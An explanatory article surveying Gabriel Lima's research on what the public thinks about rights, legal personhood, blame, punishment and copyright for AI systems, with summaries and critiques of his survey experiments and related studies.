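# Gabriel Lima's surveys of public views on AI rights and responsibility

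## Gabriel Lima and the case for asking the public about AI ethics

Gabriel Lima is a human-computer interaction researcher who studies what the public thinks about artificial intelligence (AI). He surveys people about whom they blame when an AI system does harm, what legal standing they would give it, and how they want governments to regulate it. He is a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany.

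He came to the subject as a computer scientist. According to his CV (Lima, 2025), he took a bachelor's degree (2017 to 2021) and a master's (2021 to 2023) at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea. There he worked with the data scientist Meeyoung Cha, who co-authored almost everything he wrote in those years. He spent the summer of 2023 as an intern with Elissa Redmiles at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, and in September began his doctorate under Yixin Zou, who studies privacy and security from the user's perspective. Zou's 2026 CV lists him as a current doctoral student, and the two taught a course on AI ethics and society at Ruhr University Bochum in the winter of 2025–26.

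Besides his work on AI, Lima has published a good deal on Covid-19 misinformation. His earliest AI papers, from 2020, address a dispute over European law.

### Electronic persons

The dispute began with the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for rules on who pays when a robot does damage. In the Parliament's reading, ordinary liability law covers a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and product liability requires the victim to prove a defect. But a robot that learns from its own experience might cause damage that nobody foresaw and no defect explains. The Parliament asked the Commission to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance, like car insurance, and a compensation fund. The last remedy on the list, which caused the dispute, was to give the most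 sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

That would be a form of legal personhood, the ability to hold legal rights and duties, which humans, corporations and some rivers have. The Parliament was more tentative than its critics suggested. It asked the Commission to consider the idea alongside the other options, and stated in the same resolution that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

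Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois in France, organised the opposition and appealed for signatures in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported more than 150 signatures, and *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), written by a signatory, reported 257 by June 2018. The letter dismissed electronic personhood as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed science fiction for the Parliament's picture of robots. It also argued that a robot whose legal status copied that of a natural person would acquire rights as well as duties, contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights.

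This argument works better against a broad legal status than a narrow one. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* that a legal person can have some rights and duties without others. A legal person might owe damages under civil law but not be subject to criminal law, and the Parliament had damages in mind.

The same paper gathers the academic arguments. Defenders of personhood think it would keep the law coherent, since the law already treats corporations as persons and could fit autonomous machines into the same scheme. Jacob Turner, who wrote a 2018 book on regulating AI, adds that it might make victims easier to compensate. Opponents answer that there is nothing to punish, because a machine cannot suffer and owns nothing. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raise a further worry, that the machine would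 become a liability shield, absorbing claims that humans ought to meet themselves. (They do not find the idea absurd, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017) notes. Their objection is to acting on it.)

The lack of assets seems the easiest of these objections to meet, since the law could require each robot to have a fund or an insurance policy. But a human or company would have to pay for it. If the manufacturer pays, it is hard to see what the robot's personhood adds to the compulsory insurance that the Parliament had listed separately.

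### The responsibility gap

The Parliament's worry rested on a philosophical argument. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. Ordinary machines pose no difficulty because the operating manual sets out what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual takes on responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from it. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle explodes, in which case its maker is at fault.

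Learning machines upset the arrangement because they change their own rules after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and better programming could not have ruled it out, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He also imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Matthias argues that society is not going to give up such machines, but that when one causes harm, there may be nobody who had enough control or foresight to bear the responsibility fairly. He calls this the responsibility gap.

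Several philosophers reply that the people behind the machine can close the gap by accepting responsibility, or that they already bear it. Lima and colleagues cite Deborah Johnson, who argues that a gap will open only if designers let it, and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who argues that choosing to deploy a system one neither understands nor controls is enough to make one responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control during the seizure, but she is still responsible because she knowingly took the risk. The owner of a self-driving car is in the same position, since they can foresee that kind of accident even if they can't foresee the particular one.

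This seems right about the robot dog, and Matthias partly concedes it for the lift, since he allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. But the handbook chapter also grants that a gap may exist when the harm is of a kind nobody could have expected. So the dispute is largely about how much of the harm from AI is of that kind.

### Two workshop papers

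Lima and Cha entered this debate in 2020 with two short papers for academic workshops. In one, *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, they criticize Responsible AI, an approach that shares responsibility among everyone who develops and deploys a system but excludes the system itself. To see whether this exclusion is justified, they test each party against three kinds of backward-looking responsibility (responsibility for what has already happened).

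| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | Developers and users | The AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness | Moral agency, causation, knowledge, freedom, wrongdoing | Moral agents, but a self-learning system may break the causal chain and make the outcome unknowable | Caused the harm; fails the other conditions |
| Accountability | A role in producing or preventing the outcome, a capacity to act responsibly, a causal link | Capable in principle, though unpredictability weakens both capacity and link | Clear causal link; no grasp of what acting responsibly means |
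| Liability | A legal duty to make amends, with or without moral agency | Companies already bear it | Possible only with legal personhood, plus assets or insurance |

The argument is strongest for liability, which the law already separates from fault. When an Uber car became the first autonomous vehicle to kill a pedestrian, the safety operator was the main person to blame, but Uber was liable. Volvo has promised to accept liability for its self-driving cars.

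Machines fail nearly every condition philosophers set for blame, and Lima and Cha turn instead to how people actually assign it. People look for someone to blame, beginning with whatever caused the harm, and may settle on a machine whether or not it qualifies. From this, the paper goes on to suggest that society might one day hold AI responsible alongside humans. That step is too quick, because people's willingness to blame a machine is no reason to think it deserves blame, and a company eager to deflect criticism would welcome the confusion. Lima's own view later shifted. By 2021, after collecting survey answers, Lima and colleagues judged that personhood resting on a machine's ability to fulfil duties "does not seem a viable path" for regulation.

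The other workshop paper, Lima and Cha's *Descriptive AI Ethics* (2021), proposes a research programme on public reactions. Its title is borrowed from descriptive ethics and refers to the study of what people think is right or wrong about AI, as distinct from what is right or wrong. Lima and Cha's main argument rests on the idea that responsibility is a relation in which one party holds another to account. Scholars had written at length about who might answer for a machine, but had seldom asked the people who would hold that party to account and whom the machine might injure.

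Lima and Cha also argue that companies have an incentive to ignore the public, have a great deal of influence over regulation, and may shift blame that belongs to them onto an AI system. They conclude that universities and public bodies should take the lead in finding out what people value. This is a good reason not to leave the question to industry, though it does not show how much weight the public's answers should carry.

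Lima and Cha propose a cycle in which philosophers supply questions and hypotheses about who should be responsible for AI, researchers put them to the public, and the philosophers revise their analysis based on the answers. Policymakers and designers can also use the results. Lima and Cha want interviews and other qualitative work as well as surveys. They are wary of consultations built on trolley-style dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, because few situations in which AI affects people resemble those dilemmas. They also doubt attempts to convert moral judgments into a mathematical model, which could lose the variety in people's views and reinforce existing discrimination.

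### Objections

What people think does not settle what is right. Two critics make this point about punishment in response to John Danaher's "retribution gap", the mismatch between people's wish to punish someone for a harm done by a machine and the lack of anyone who deserves it. As Lima and colleagues report, Steven Kraaijeveld argues that people can control their retributive intuitions, and Sætra argues that a clash between intuition and law is dangerous only if it destabilises institutions. On either view, the public's wish to punish robots does not by itself give legislators a reason to do so.

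Lima concedes most of this. The 2021 paper expressly does not argue that the law should punish machines, and it treats public opinion as one input among several. Its case for asking the public is practical. If legal responsibility drifts too far from the ordinary conception, people no longer recognise the law that governs them, and it becomes "law in the books" instead of "law in action". Surveys can show lawmakers where that is likely, and lawmakers can then change the rule, explain it better or go ahead regardless. Lima and Cha were less careful in *Descriptive AI Ethics*, where they wanted policy to "reflect public expectations", which demands much more of lawmakers than taking survey results into account.

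Lima and colleagues accept that lay judgments contain "harmful and irrational biases". These biases don't refute the modest form of the argument either, because a government does well to expect public anger at a court ruling even when that anger is prejudiced.

The public's limited knowledge of AI is a harder objection to set aside. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), a survey of 4,006 people in eight countries, found signs of approval for a "hyped, but poorly known, technology". *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024) asked Germans about systems that recognise people at a distance. The draft of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sorted these systems by timing and purpose. Respondents' opinions did not follow those distinctions, and the researchers came to doubt whether citizens can take part in such a detailed discussion. Still, people more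 aware of the discrimination these systems can cause were more likely to want a ban. Lay respondents may therefore have intelligible reasons for their views but be of little help with the details of regulation. Better questions might produce more useful answers, and *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) argues for asking about specific risks and the trade-offs people would accept.

Lima's reply is weakest against the possibility that many respondents have no settled view. Survey answers can warn of public reaction only as far as the opinions behind them are stable, and someone who has considered robot liability for a few minutes in an online survey may react quite differently to a real death. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites early evidence that awareness of the AI Act is uneven and that support for it varies with political orientation and exposure to information.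 Lima and colleagues also suggest that telling people what punishing a machine could achieve might nudge their judgments. They infer this from correlations, so it is only a hypothesis. If it holds, a survey's wording helps create the opinions it records. The sensible response is to vary the wording deliberately and measure how the answers change.

### Reading the surveys

In a vignette experiment, people judge a short story whose details the researchers vary at random. In the 2021 study by Lima and colleagues, 3,315 US residents each considered a harm in medicine or in war. The researchers randomly assigned the setting, the type of agent (an AI program, a robot or a human) and whether it acted under supervision or alone. Because of this random assignment, a reliable difference between the groups' average answers must come from the detail that differs. People answer on a scale, for instance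 five points from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour). The study found an average of −0.96 for letting machines hold assets, which means that people leaned clearly against it, although the answers varied enough that some people must have leaned the other way. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, but with thousands of respondents even a trivial difference can be significant. The effect size measures how big the difference is. Both the type of agent and its autonomy significantly affected how responsible people held it, but partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains after setting the other factors aside, was 0.35 for the type of agent, a very large effect, and 0.01 for autonomy, a slight one. Cohen's d and Hedges' g instead express the gap between two averages in standard deviations;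 by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 large.

Lima now describes his research as having three connected directions. The first examines people's expectations and opinions of high-risk AI systems to inform ethical and legal debate, and includes a 2026 study of whether citizens agree with the AI Act. The second uses experiments to study the effect of prevalent narratives about AI on public opinion. He places his 2020 survey on rights for AI and robots in this group. The third examines the dominant positions and proposed solutions in the ethical and legal debate, and includes a 2026 paper with Ankolika De and Zou on how companies talk about the safety of generative AI.

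## Which rights people would grant to AI

The law can give a legal person some rights and withhold others, so a survey can ask about each right separately. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 US residents about 11 possible rights for AI and robots. They recruited the respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Scholars had already proposed some of these rights for machines, such as the right to hold assets. Others, such as the right to enter contracts, already belong to corporations. The survey included the right to a nationality because Saudi Arabia had made a robot called Sophia an honorary citizen in 2017.

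Each participant rated a statement about each right from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read one of four short texts about legal personhood, and then rated the rights again. The researchers randomly varied the phrasing of each right, whether the statements were about robots or AI programs, and whether the machine was described as fully autonomous. The table gives the average ratings across all versions.

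| Right | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.171 | 0.209 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.391 | −0.180 |
| Copyright | −0.392 | −0.253 |
| Privacy | −0.577 | −0.408 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.739 | −0.543 |
| Payment for work | −0.801 | −0.508 |
| Nationality | −0.807 | −0.513 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.548 |
| Entering contracts | about −0.86 | −0.566 |
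| Life | −0.964 | −0.668 |
| Holding assets | −0.980 | −0.658 |

(The paper prints the first rating for contracts as 0.863, which would make it the most popular right of all. The minus sign must have dropped out, because the paper also describes participants as mostly opposed, and its other figures imply a rating of about −0.858.)

At first, people tended to oppose every right except protection from cruelty. The right to hold assets had the lowest average rating, close to the one in Lima's 2021 study of punishment. This complicates the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons, who would need assets to pay for the damage they cause. The low rating for a right to life is less surprising, because such a right would stop people from switching a machine off.

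Support did not differ reliably overall between statements about robots and statements about AI programs. Describing the machine as fully autonomous raised support slightly (Hedges' g = 0.104). People under 35 were more favourable than older people, and liberals and moderates were more favourable than conservatives.

### What the four texts changed

Lima and colleagues used explanatory texts to test whether people opposed AI rights because of misconceptions, particularly the belief that only humans can have legal rights. One text gave examples of non-human rights holders, such as corporations and the Whanganui River in New Zealand. A second explained that legal personhood isn't limited to natural entities, and a third explained that scholars disagree about what it requires. The fourth described people whom the law once denied rights, such as slaves and women, or still gives fewer rights,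 such as children. Participants spent an average of about a minute and a half reading and had to answer a question about the text correctly before continuing.

The average rating for AI's right to sue and be sued rose from −0.83, near "somewhat disagree", to −0.548, about halfway between that answer and neutral. This was a small effect (g = 0.209). Among people who read about non-human rights holders, however, the average rose by 0.598, roughly twice as much.

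Across all 11 rights, the non-human examples had the largest effect (g = 0.440), followed by the direct explanation (0.278) and the account of scholarly disagreement (0.143). The examples of humans without full rights had the smallest effect (0.127). No right's average rating moved from disagreement to agreement. Copyright came closest, at −0.026 among people who had read the non-human examples. However, about 17% of those who had opposed the rights overall were in favour after reading.

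It is unclear how much of this change was real persuasion. The researchers acknowledge that their texts were somewhat supportive of AI rights, and no participants read a text that opposed such rights or dealt with an unrelated subject. Participants answered nearly the same questions before and after reading, within a few minutes, and could easily have guessed which way the researchers expected them to move. Lima and colleagues reply that people spent long enough on the texts to take them in, and that the ratings moved consistently upwards. But people who were guessing what the researchers wanted would also have raised their ratings consistently, so the second point doesn't show that the texts persuaded them.

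The differences between the texts are better evidence, because participants read randomly assigned texts and all had the same opportunity to guess the desired answer. The non-human examples raised ratings by 0.408 points on average, and the human examples by only 0.128. The gap of 0.28 points is a more cautious estimate of the effect of the non-human examples' content, though it may still be too high if those examples also made the desired answer more obvious.

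The most effective text also told participants that corporations can sue and make contracts, and support for these two rights then shifted most. The researchers suspect a connection. This information is relevant to someone who thought that only humans could sue, but the result suggests that people were responding to a particular legal fact about corporations, so it is weak evidence of broader sympathy for machines.

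Mechanical Turk workers are not typical Americans, and nearly half of this sample called themselves liberal. The researchers therefore repeated the study with 164 US residents whom Qualtrics, a survey company, had matched to the population by gender, age and region. The two samples ranked the rights similarly, with a correlation of 0.855 before the texts and 0.664 after them, which supports the order of the rights in the table. The repeat study is weaker evidence for the exact level of support, which the researchers chose not to compare because the survey looked different on the two platforms. It is also a weak check on the persuasion results because it had only about 40 people per text.

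### Protection without a right

The one positive result, on protection against cruelty, depends on wording. Some statements used the word "right", as in "Robots should have the right against cruel punishment or treatment", and others expressed the same protection without it. Support was clearly lower when the word appeared (g of at least 0.389 before participants read the texts). The average of 0.171 pools all the wordings, so support for an explicit right against cruelty must have been lower than that.

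Lima and colleagues conclude that people disapprove of cruelty to machines but don't think a right is a reasonable way to prevent it. They took the idea from Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots. She proposed protecting social robots for the sake of humans, because someone who gets used to abusing a lifelike robot may come to treat people badly. Kant had said much the same about animals. The survey's conclusion fits Darling's argument, since a person can accept her argument while believing that the robot itself is owed nothing.

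The word "right" didn't always lower support, and people favored copyright more when the statement included the word. They were less willing to accept "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" than a plain statement of a right to life, presumably because the first wording spells out what the right would forbid. Since phrasing sometimes changed what people thought they were agreeing to, a single percentage from a poll on "robot rights" may partly reflect how the question was worded.

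### Does contact with AI art change its maker's moral standing?

Darling's argument leaves open whether a machine could matter morally for its own sake. Many philosophers think this depends on its properties, above all whether it is conscious or can feel. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh instead defend a social-relational theory, on which moral standing comes from relationships. For Gunkel, it arises from how we respond to others when we encounter them, before we know anything about their inner workings. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out, his approach could therefore include AI systems even if we haven't settled whether they are sentient. In Coeckelbergh's more indirect version, a robot could gain standing because humans, who matter in themselves, value it or become attached to it.

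Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, tested whether anything like this happens when people look at AI-generated art. They first showed 45 people a set of AI-generated images and asked them to guess whether a human or an AI had made each one. They kept the ten images for which the guesses were most evenly split.

In the first experiment, 140 people priced the ten images at anything up to $10,000 and answered questions about the mind of the system that made them. Half did the pricing first and half answered the questions first, to test whether seeing the art affected the system's perceived standing. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who had already seen the images rated the system's capacity for experience, such as feeling pain or happiness, at 0.42, compared with 0.25 for those who had not. They rated its agency, which includes thinking and planning,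 at 1.74, compared with 1.97. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 263 people, tested Coeckelbergh's idea by varying how highly other people seemed to value the art. After pricing an image, participants saw either a typical price from the first experiment, a third of that price, or three times that price. They also rated six statements about moral standing, including whether the system "deserves protection" and "can have rights". These ratings averaged only 1.17 out of 4, and Lima and colleagues detected no difference between the groups. The inflated prices made people value the images more, but people who saw those prices credited the system with less agency than people who answered before seeing any art.

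These null results are weak evidence against the theory. The first experiment was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one. Pricing ten pictures is also a limited form of relationship, as the researchers concede, and a high price is a poor measure of attachment. More fundamentally, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh make claims about what should ground moral standing, not about what people perceive. The researchers say they did not set out to confirm or debunk either view.

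The researchers draw one positive conclusion, that judgments about an entity's properties may be linked to how people relate to it. Their evidence is that people who considered the system's mind before pricing the images gave an average price of about $2,150, compared with about $3,240 for those who priced the images first. This substantial gap did not reappear in the second experiment. The researchers suggest that seeing other people's prices masked it, which is possible, but I would put little weight on the effect without a replication.

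### Who should own AI-generated art

Copyright was among the less unpopular rights in the 2020 survey, but respondents could say only whether the machine should have it. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), which they presented at a conference in 2025, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles let people choose among the machine and several groups of humans.

To make the question less abstract, they held an art competition with 432 US participants. Ninety-five "creators" made images with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. Another 169 people made their own entries, then judged four creators' images each, and 168 only judged. The makers of the ten best-rated images each won $25 and a place in an online exhibition. Judges could see every instruction a creator had typed and every image the creator had rejected.

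The researchers asked about creativity, effort and skill because courts in different countries rely on different combinations of these. Participants mildly agreed that making the images had taken creativity and effort, and were neutral about skill. They then rated who counted as an author on a seven-point scale, where zero is neutral, and said who should have the right to display and copy the image. They could choose as many parties as they liked.

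| Party | Authorship (average) | Would give it commercial rights | Would give it non-commercial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who used the AI | 0.508 | over 60% | over 60% |
| Artists whose work trained the AI | 0.579 | about 50% | about 50% |
| The AI model | 0.031 | about 19% | about 27% |
| Company that developed the AI | −0.479 | about 33% | about 41% |

The support for artists is surprising, because ordinary copyright doesn't give painters a claim on every later work influenced by theirs. The instructions may have increased this support by explaining that such models learn from human-created content. The researchers reasonably reply that any accurate explanation would have to mention this. Participants were less willing to call the company an author than to call the model one, yet more of them would give the company rights. Perhaps they thought a company could use those rights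 and a model couldn't.

Lima and colleagues also looked for self-interest and found it in the scores that decided the prizes, where creators rated their own images between 1.7 and 2 points higher than the judges did, on a scale from 0 to 10. But they were no more likely than the judges to say that the user should own the rights, and they claimed less authorship for themselves than competing judges gave them. One explanation the researchers offer is that authorship brings liability as well as credit, for instance if the image infringes someone else's copyright.

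They conclude that self-interest appears when real money is at stake but not when the rights are hypothetical. This is plausible, but the experiment can't quite establish it, because everyone who made an image was also competing for a prize, and people tend to overrate things they have made even without one. Competitors also didn't mark down their rivals' work, which judges motivated only by money would have done. A version without prize money would help to separate the desire for money from pride in one's own work.

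This matters most for the answers about artists, because saying that artists deserve a share cost the participants nothing. The researchers acknowledge that people might answer differently if the share came out of their own $25.

Other evidence suggests that the sympathy for artists is widespread, at least in the abstract. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who work on AI in universities or companies. Ninety percent of the public respondents and 64% of the practitioners opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted material without explicit consent. Only 4% of the public respondents were in favour, compared with 31% of the practitioners, who have more to gain from it.

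### Newer surveys

The 2020 survey predates ChatGPT and asked about autonomous machines without specifying whether they could feel anything. More recent surveys usually ask people to suppose that an AI is sentient, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from 2020.

The most detailed survey is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for which Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues questioned a representative sample of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that perceive and feel things from their own point of view. The typical member of the public put the chance that such systems already existed at 5%, and the chance that they would exist by 2100 at 60%.

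More people agreed than disagreed that an AI with feelings, if one existed, should have some protections, such as respect, protection by law and the kind of care people give to pets. Support was weakest for autonomy and for civil and political rights, such as voting and citizenship. Large majorities thought that such an AI should have duties, including being accountable for its actions. Broadly, as in 2020, people were more willing to protect a machine than to treat it as a citizen. At least one result differed, as freedom of expression was now among the least popular rights. Even assuming that AI had feelings, people were much less willing to protect it than animals or the environment, and their support was closer to their support for protecting businesses.

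The figure other papers quote most often is 38%, the share of Americans who support legal rights for sentient AI. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) takes it from the AIMS project, a series of US surveys on AI and sentience. According to *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), the data come from 3,500 people surveyed between 2021 and 2023. In the same data, 20% thought that some AI was already sentient and 69% wanted to ban the development of sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 31% of the public favoured a government ban on AI with subjective experience. The questions differed, but such a wide gap suggests that many people have no firm view.

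Loakman and Lin's survey is more recent, from 2025, although its sample was mostly European and recruited through mailing lists and social media. Most of the public and most practitioners rejected the idea that AI can think or be conscious, or ever will. Practitioners were less sure that AI will never need protections like human rights. Of them, 42% strongly rejected the idea that it will, 17% mildly rejected it, 21% were neutral, and about a fifth agreed with it.

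### Is the question worth asking?

According to Lima and colleagues, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argue that the robot-rights debate diverts attention from more urgent problems, such as privacy and fairness, and that scholars should avoid it altogether. AI systems already harm people, while the machines that might deserve rights are hypothetical.

Other opponents of AI rights evidently think the debate is worth having. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue at length that personhood for today's most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind for personhood. If Hoel and Aguirre are right about the danger, ignoring the subject would be a poor way to prevent it, especially when a substantial minority of the public already favours some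 legal rights for sentient AI.

I think Birhane and van Dijk's objection is fair to parts of the 2020 survey. I find it hard to see how knowing Americans' views on a robot's nationality helps anyone harmed by an AI system. Assets and copyright are different, because deciding what a machine can own also decides which people get the money. In the art competition, half of the participants wanted to give the artists a share of the rights, and asking only about the machine's claim would have missed this.

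## Whom people hold responsible, punish and expect to pay

The European Parliament's idea of electronic persons was more about a duty to pay for damage than about rights. People who would refuse a machine most rights might still want to hold it responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. A person can be responsible for a job without being to blame when it goes wrong, and a company may owe compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) distinguished eight of these meanings and asked people about each in the context of bail decisions.

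### Eight senses of responsibility

American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or fail to appear in court. The news organisation ProPublica published data on 7,214 defendants whom the program had scored in Broward County, Florida, including whether they reoffended within two years. Lima and colleagues took 100 of these cases and turned each score into a recommendation to grant or refuse bail.

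In the first experiment, 200 US residents read about junior judges who took advice from either an AI program or another judge, and always followed it. In the second, 194 read about a fictional court in which either the program or a judge made the decision alone. Each participant read four cases of each kind and rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). For some participants the statements were about the defendant's rights, as in the table, and for others they were about preventing further crime. The last two columns show how much higher the ratings were for humans than for AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

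| Sense | Statement about the judge or AI program | Adviser | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | It is their task to protect the defendant's rights | 0.334* | 0.282* |
| Authority | They have the authority to protect those rights | 0.753* | 0.885* |
| Power | They have the skills needed to protect them | 0.649* | 0.799* |
| Obligation | They should ensure that the rights are protected | 0.279* | 0.206* |
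| Answerability | They should justify their advice or decision | 0.168* | −0.023 |
| Cause | Their decision led to the violation or protection of the rights | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Blame | They should be blamed for the violation | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Praise (paired with blame) | They should be praised for the protection | 0.128 | 0.461* |
| Liability | They should compensate the defendant | 0.122 | −0.054 |

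A task is something to do oneself, while an obligation may only require making sure that somebody does it. Participants assigned more of both to humans than to AI, and saw humans as much better qualified and more clearly in charge. They rated answerability highest for both humans and AI. Lima and colleagues conclude that courts should not expect the public to accept a program that cannot explain its decisions.

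Ratings of causation, blame and liability did not differ detectably between AI and humans, which the researchers interpret as people holding both similarly responsible for the consequences. However, blame and liability had the lowest ratings of all for both, so participants came closer to blaming neither than to blaming both. The researchers suggest that participants saw so little need for compensation because reoffending depends on much besides a judge's decision, and because at least 21 US states paid nothing to people they had wrongly imprisoned.

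Failing to find a difference also does not show that there is none. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect of 0.5. Because each participant rated both humans and AI, the experiments could pick up some smaller differences, such as the 0.206 points for obligation. But participants saw the statements on blame and liability only in cases where those statements applied, which left fewer answers to compare. The experiments could therefore have missed a modest tendency to blame humans more.

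Lima and colleagues' explanation for equal blame is also incomplete. They draw on the Path Model of Blame, by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which people first ask whether an agent caused the harm. Participants rated humans and AI similarly on causation, so similar blame seems to follow. But in the same model, blame for an unintended harm also depends on whether the agent was obliged and able to prevent it. Participants rated humans higher on both, so the model would seem to predict more blame for humans.

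### The wish to punish machines

In Lima's other 2021 experiment, 3,315 people judged a legal offence in medicine or war. They wanted to punish humans much more than AI programs and robots (an average of 2.41 compared with 1.42, on a scale from 0 to 3) and held humans much more responsible (2.34 compared with 1.48). They thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing (0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans), yet many still wanted to punish them.

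Participants also doubted that punishing a machine would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, the idea that punishment would deter it from future offences averaged −0.75, and the idea that punishment would satisfy retribution averaged −0.89. Only reform, the idea that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing, scored above neutral, at 0.55. Participants were also unwilling to give machines what legal punishment requires. Besides assets, this includes physical independence, without which it is hard to imagine what a criminal sentence would take away. Support for granting machines physical independence averaged −0.55.

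People who expected punishment to deter a machine wanted to punish it more (r = 0.34), as did those who expected it to satisfy retribution (r = 0.28). Belief that punishment would reform a machine was unrelated to the wish to punish it (r = −0.02), which counts against the researchers' suggestion that reform may be a crucial motive. Besides, reforming a machine probably means reprogramming it, which an engineer can do without a trial.

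The order of the questions makes the contradiction more convincing. Participants in the machine groups said whether punishment would work before they read about the offence. Those who said it would not, and wanted to appear consistent, would then have avoided punishing the machine, so the order should have hidden the contradiction. But participants who read about a human skipped those questions. Thinking about the purpose of punishing machines may have changed how severely the machine groups judged the machine, so the exact size of the gap between humans and machines is uncertain. A repeat with 244 people, chosen to resemble the US population, gave similar results.

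The averages again hide disagreement, since a sizeable number of participants wanted no punishment for the machine at all. Participants also wanted to punish the people and companies behind the machine, such as its supervisor and manufacturer, so those who wanted to punish the machine were not necessarily letting humans off. Participants wanted to punish the supervisor more when the supervisor was overseeing the machine, and the other parties more when it acted alone.

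### Danaher's retribution gap

John Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway in Ireland, had predicted something close to this wish to punish a machine that cannot deserve it. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), he observes that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment. Many philosophers think they are right to do so. Danaher argues that robots will cause more harm as they spread but are unlikely to meet the conditions for deserving punishment. If no human deserves it either, people will want to punish someone and find no appropriate target.

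Danaher considers this harder to fix than a gap in liability. That seems right, because an insurer can pay someone's damages but can't deserve punishment in their place. He warns that the public might pick a scapegoat, or that the rule of law might suffer if courts ignored such a common intuition.

Kraaijeveld replies that people can control their retributive urges, but this is not true of everyone. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at other self-driving vehicles and slashed their tyres. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), another of Lima's papers, treats this vandalism as an extreme example of the public's reaction. But a few attacks don't show that most people can't restrain themselves. Sætra replies that the clash with the law matters only if it destabilises institutions. That is harder to show, since people often disagree with court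 decisions without losing faith in courts.

The survey supports Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish machines. It gives less support to his account of why, because most participants did not think that punishment would achieve retribution. They may have had another motive, such as expressing disapproval, or they may not have known their own motives. In the bail study, Lima and colleagues cite psychological research in which people chose punishments mostly out of a desire for retribution but overestimated the influence of practical aims such as deterrence.

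The survey cannot show whether either reply is right. To test Kraaijeveld's, researchers would have to give people reasons for restraint and see whether they still wanted to punish the machine. To test Sætra's, they would need evidence about trust in courts after real cases. It is also unclear how many people would still want to punish the machine once a court had punished its manufacturer. If few would, the gap would be small whenever a manufacturer was at fault.

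Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public unsatisfied. Some legal scholars want to name a person in advance who would answer for an AI's crimes. But Christina Mulligan, who has written on revenge against robots, objects that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

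Ungless and colleagues describe Lima's surveys as vital first work, but point out that people may not act the way they answer. In a 2004 experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, participants who discovered that a computer had cheated them in dividing a sum of money gave up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's share, though they acknowledged afterwards that money meant nothing to it. Surveys of considered opinions may miss this kind of spite. Ungless and colleagues also want to know whether the public would regard deleting an AI, or making it do useful work, as punishment. Lima's participants rated how much to punish a machine without choosing a penalty, so they may have had different penalties in mind.

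### Why the two studies differ

Participants in the punishment study held humans much more accountable than machines, but those in the bail study apparently did not. Lima and colleagues point out that the bail study defined liability as compensating the victim, whereas punishment also covers retribution and reform. A person might want a machine's victims to be compensated without wanting the machine to suffer.

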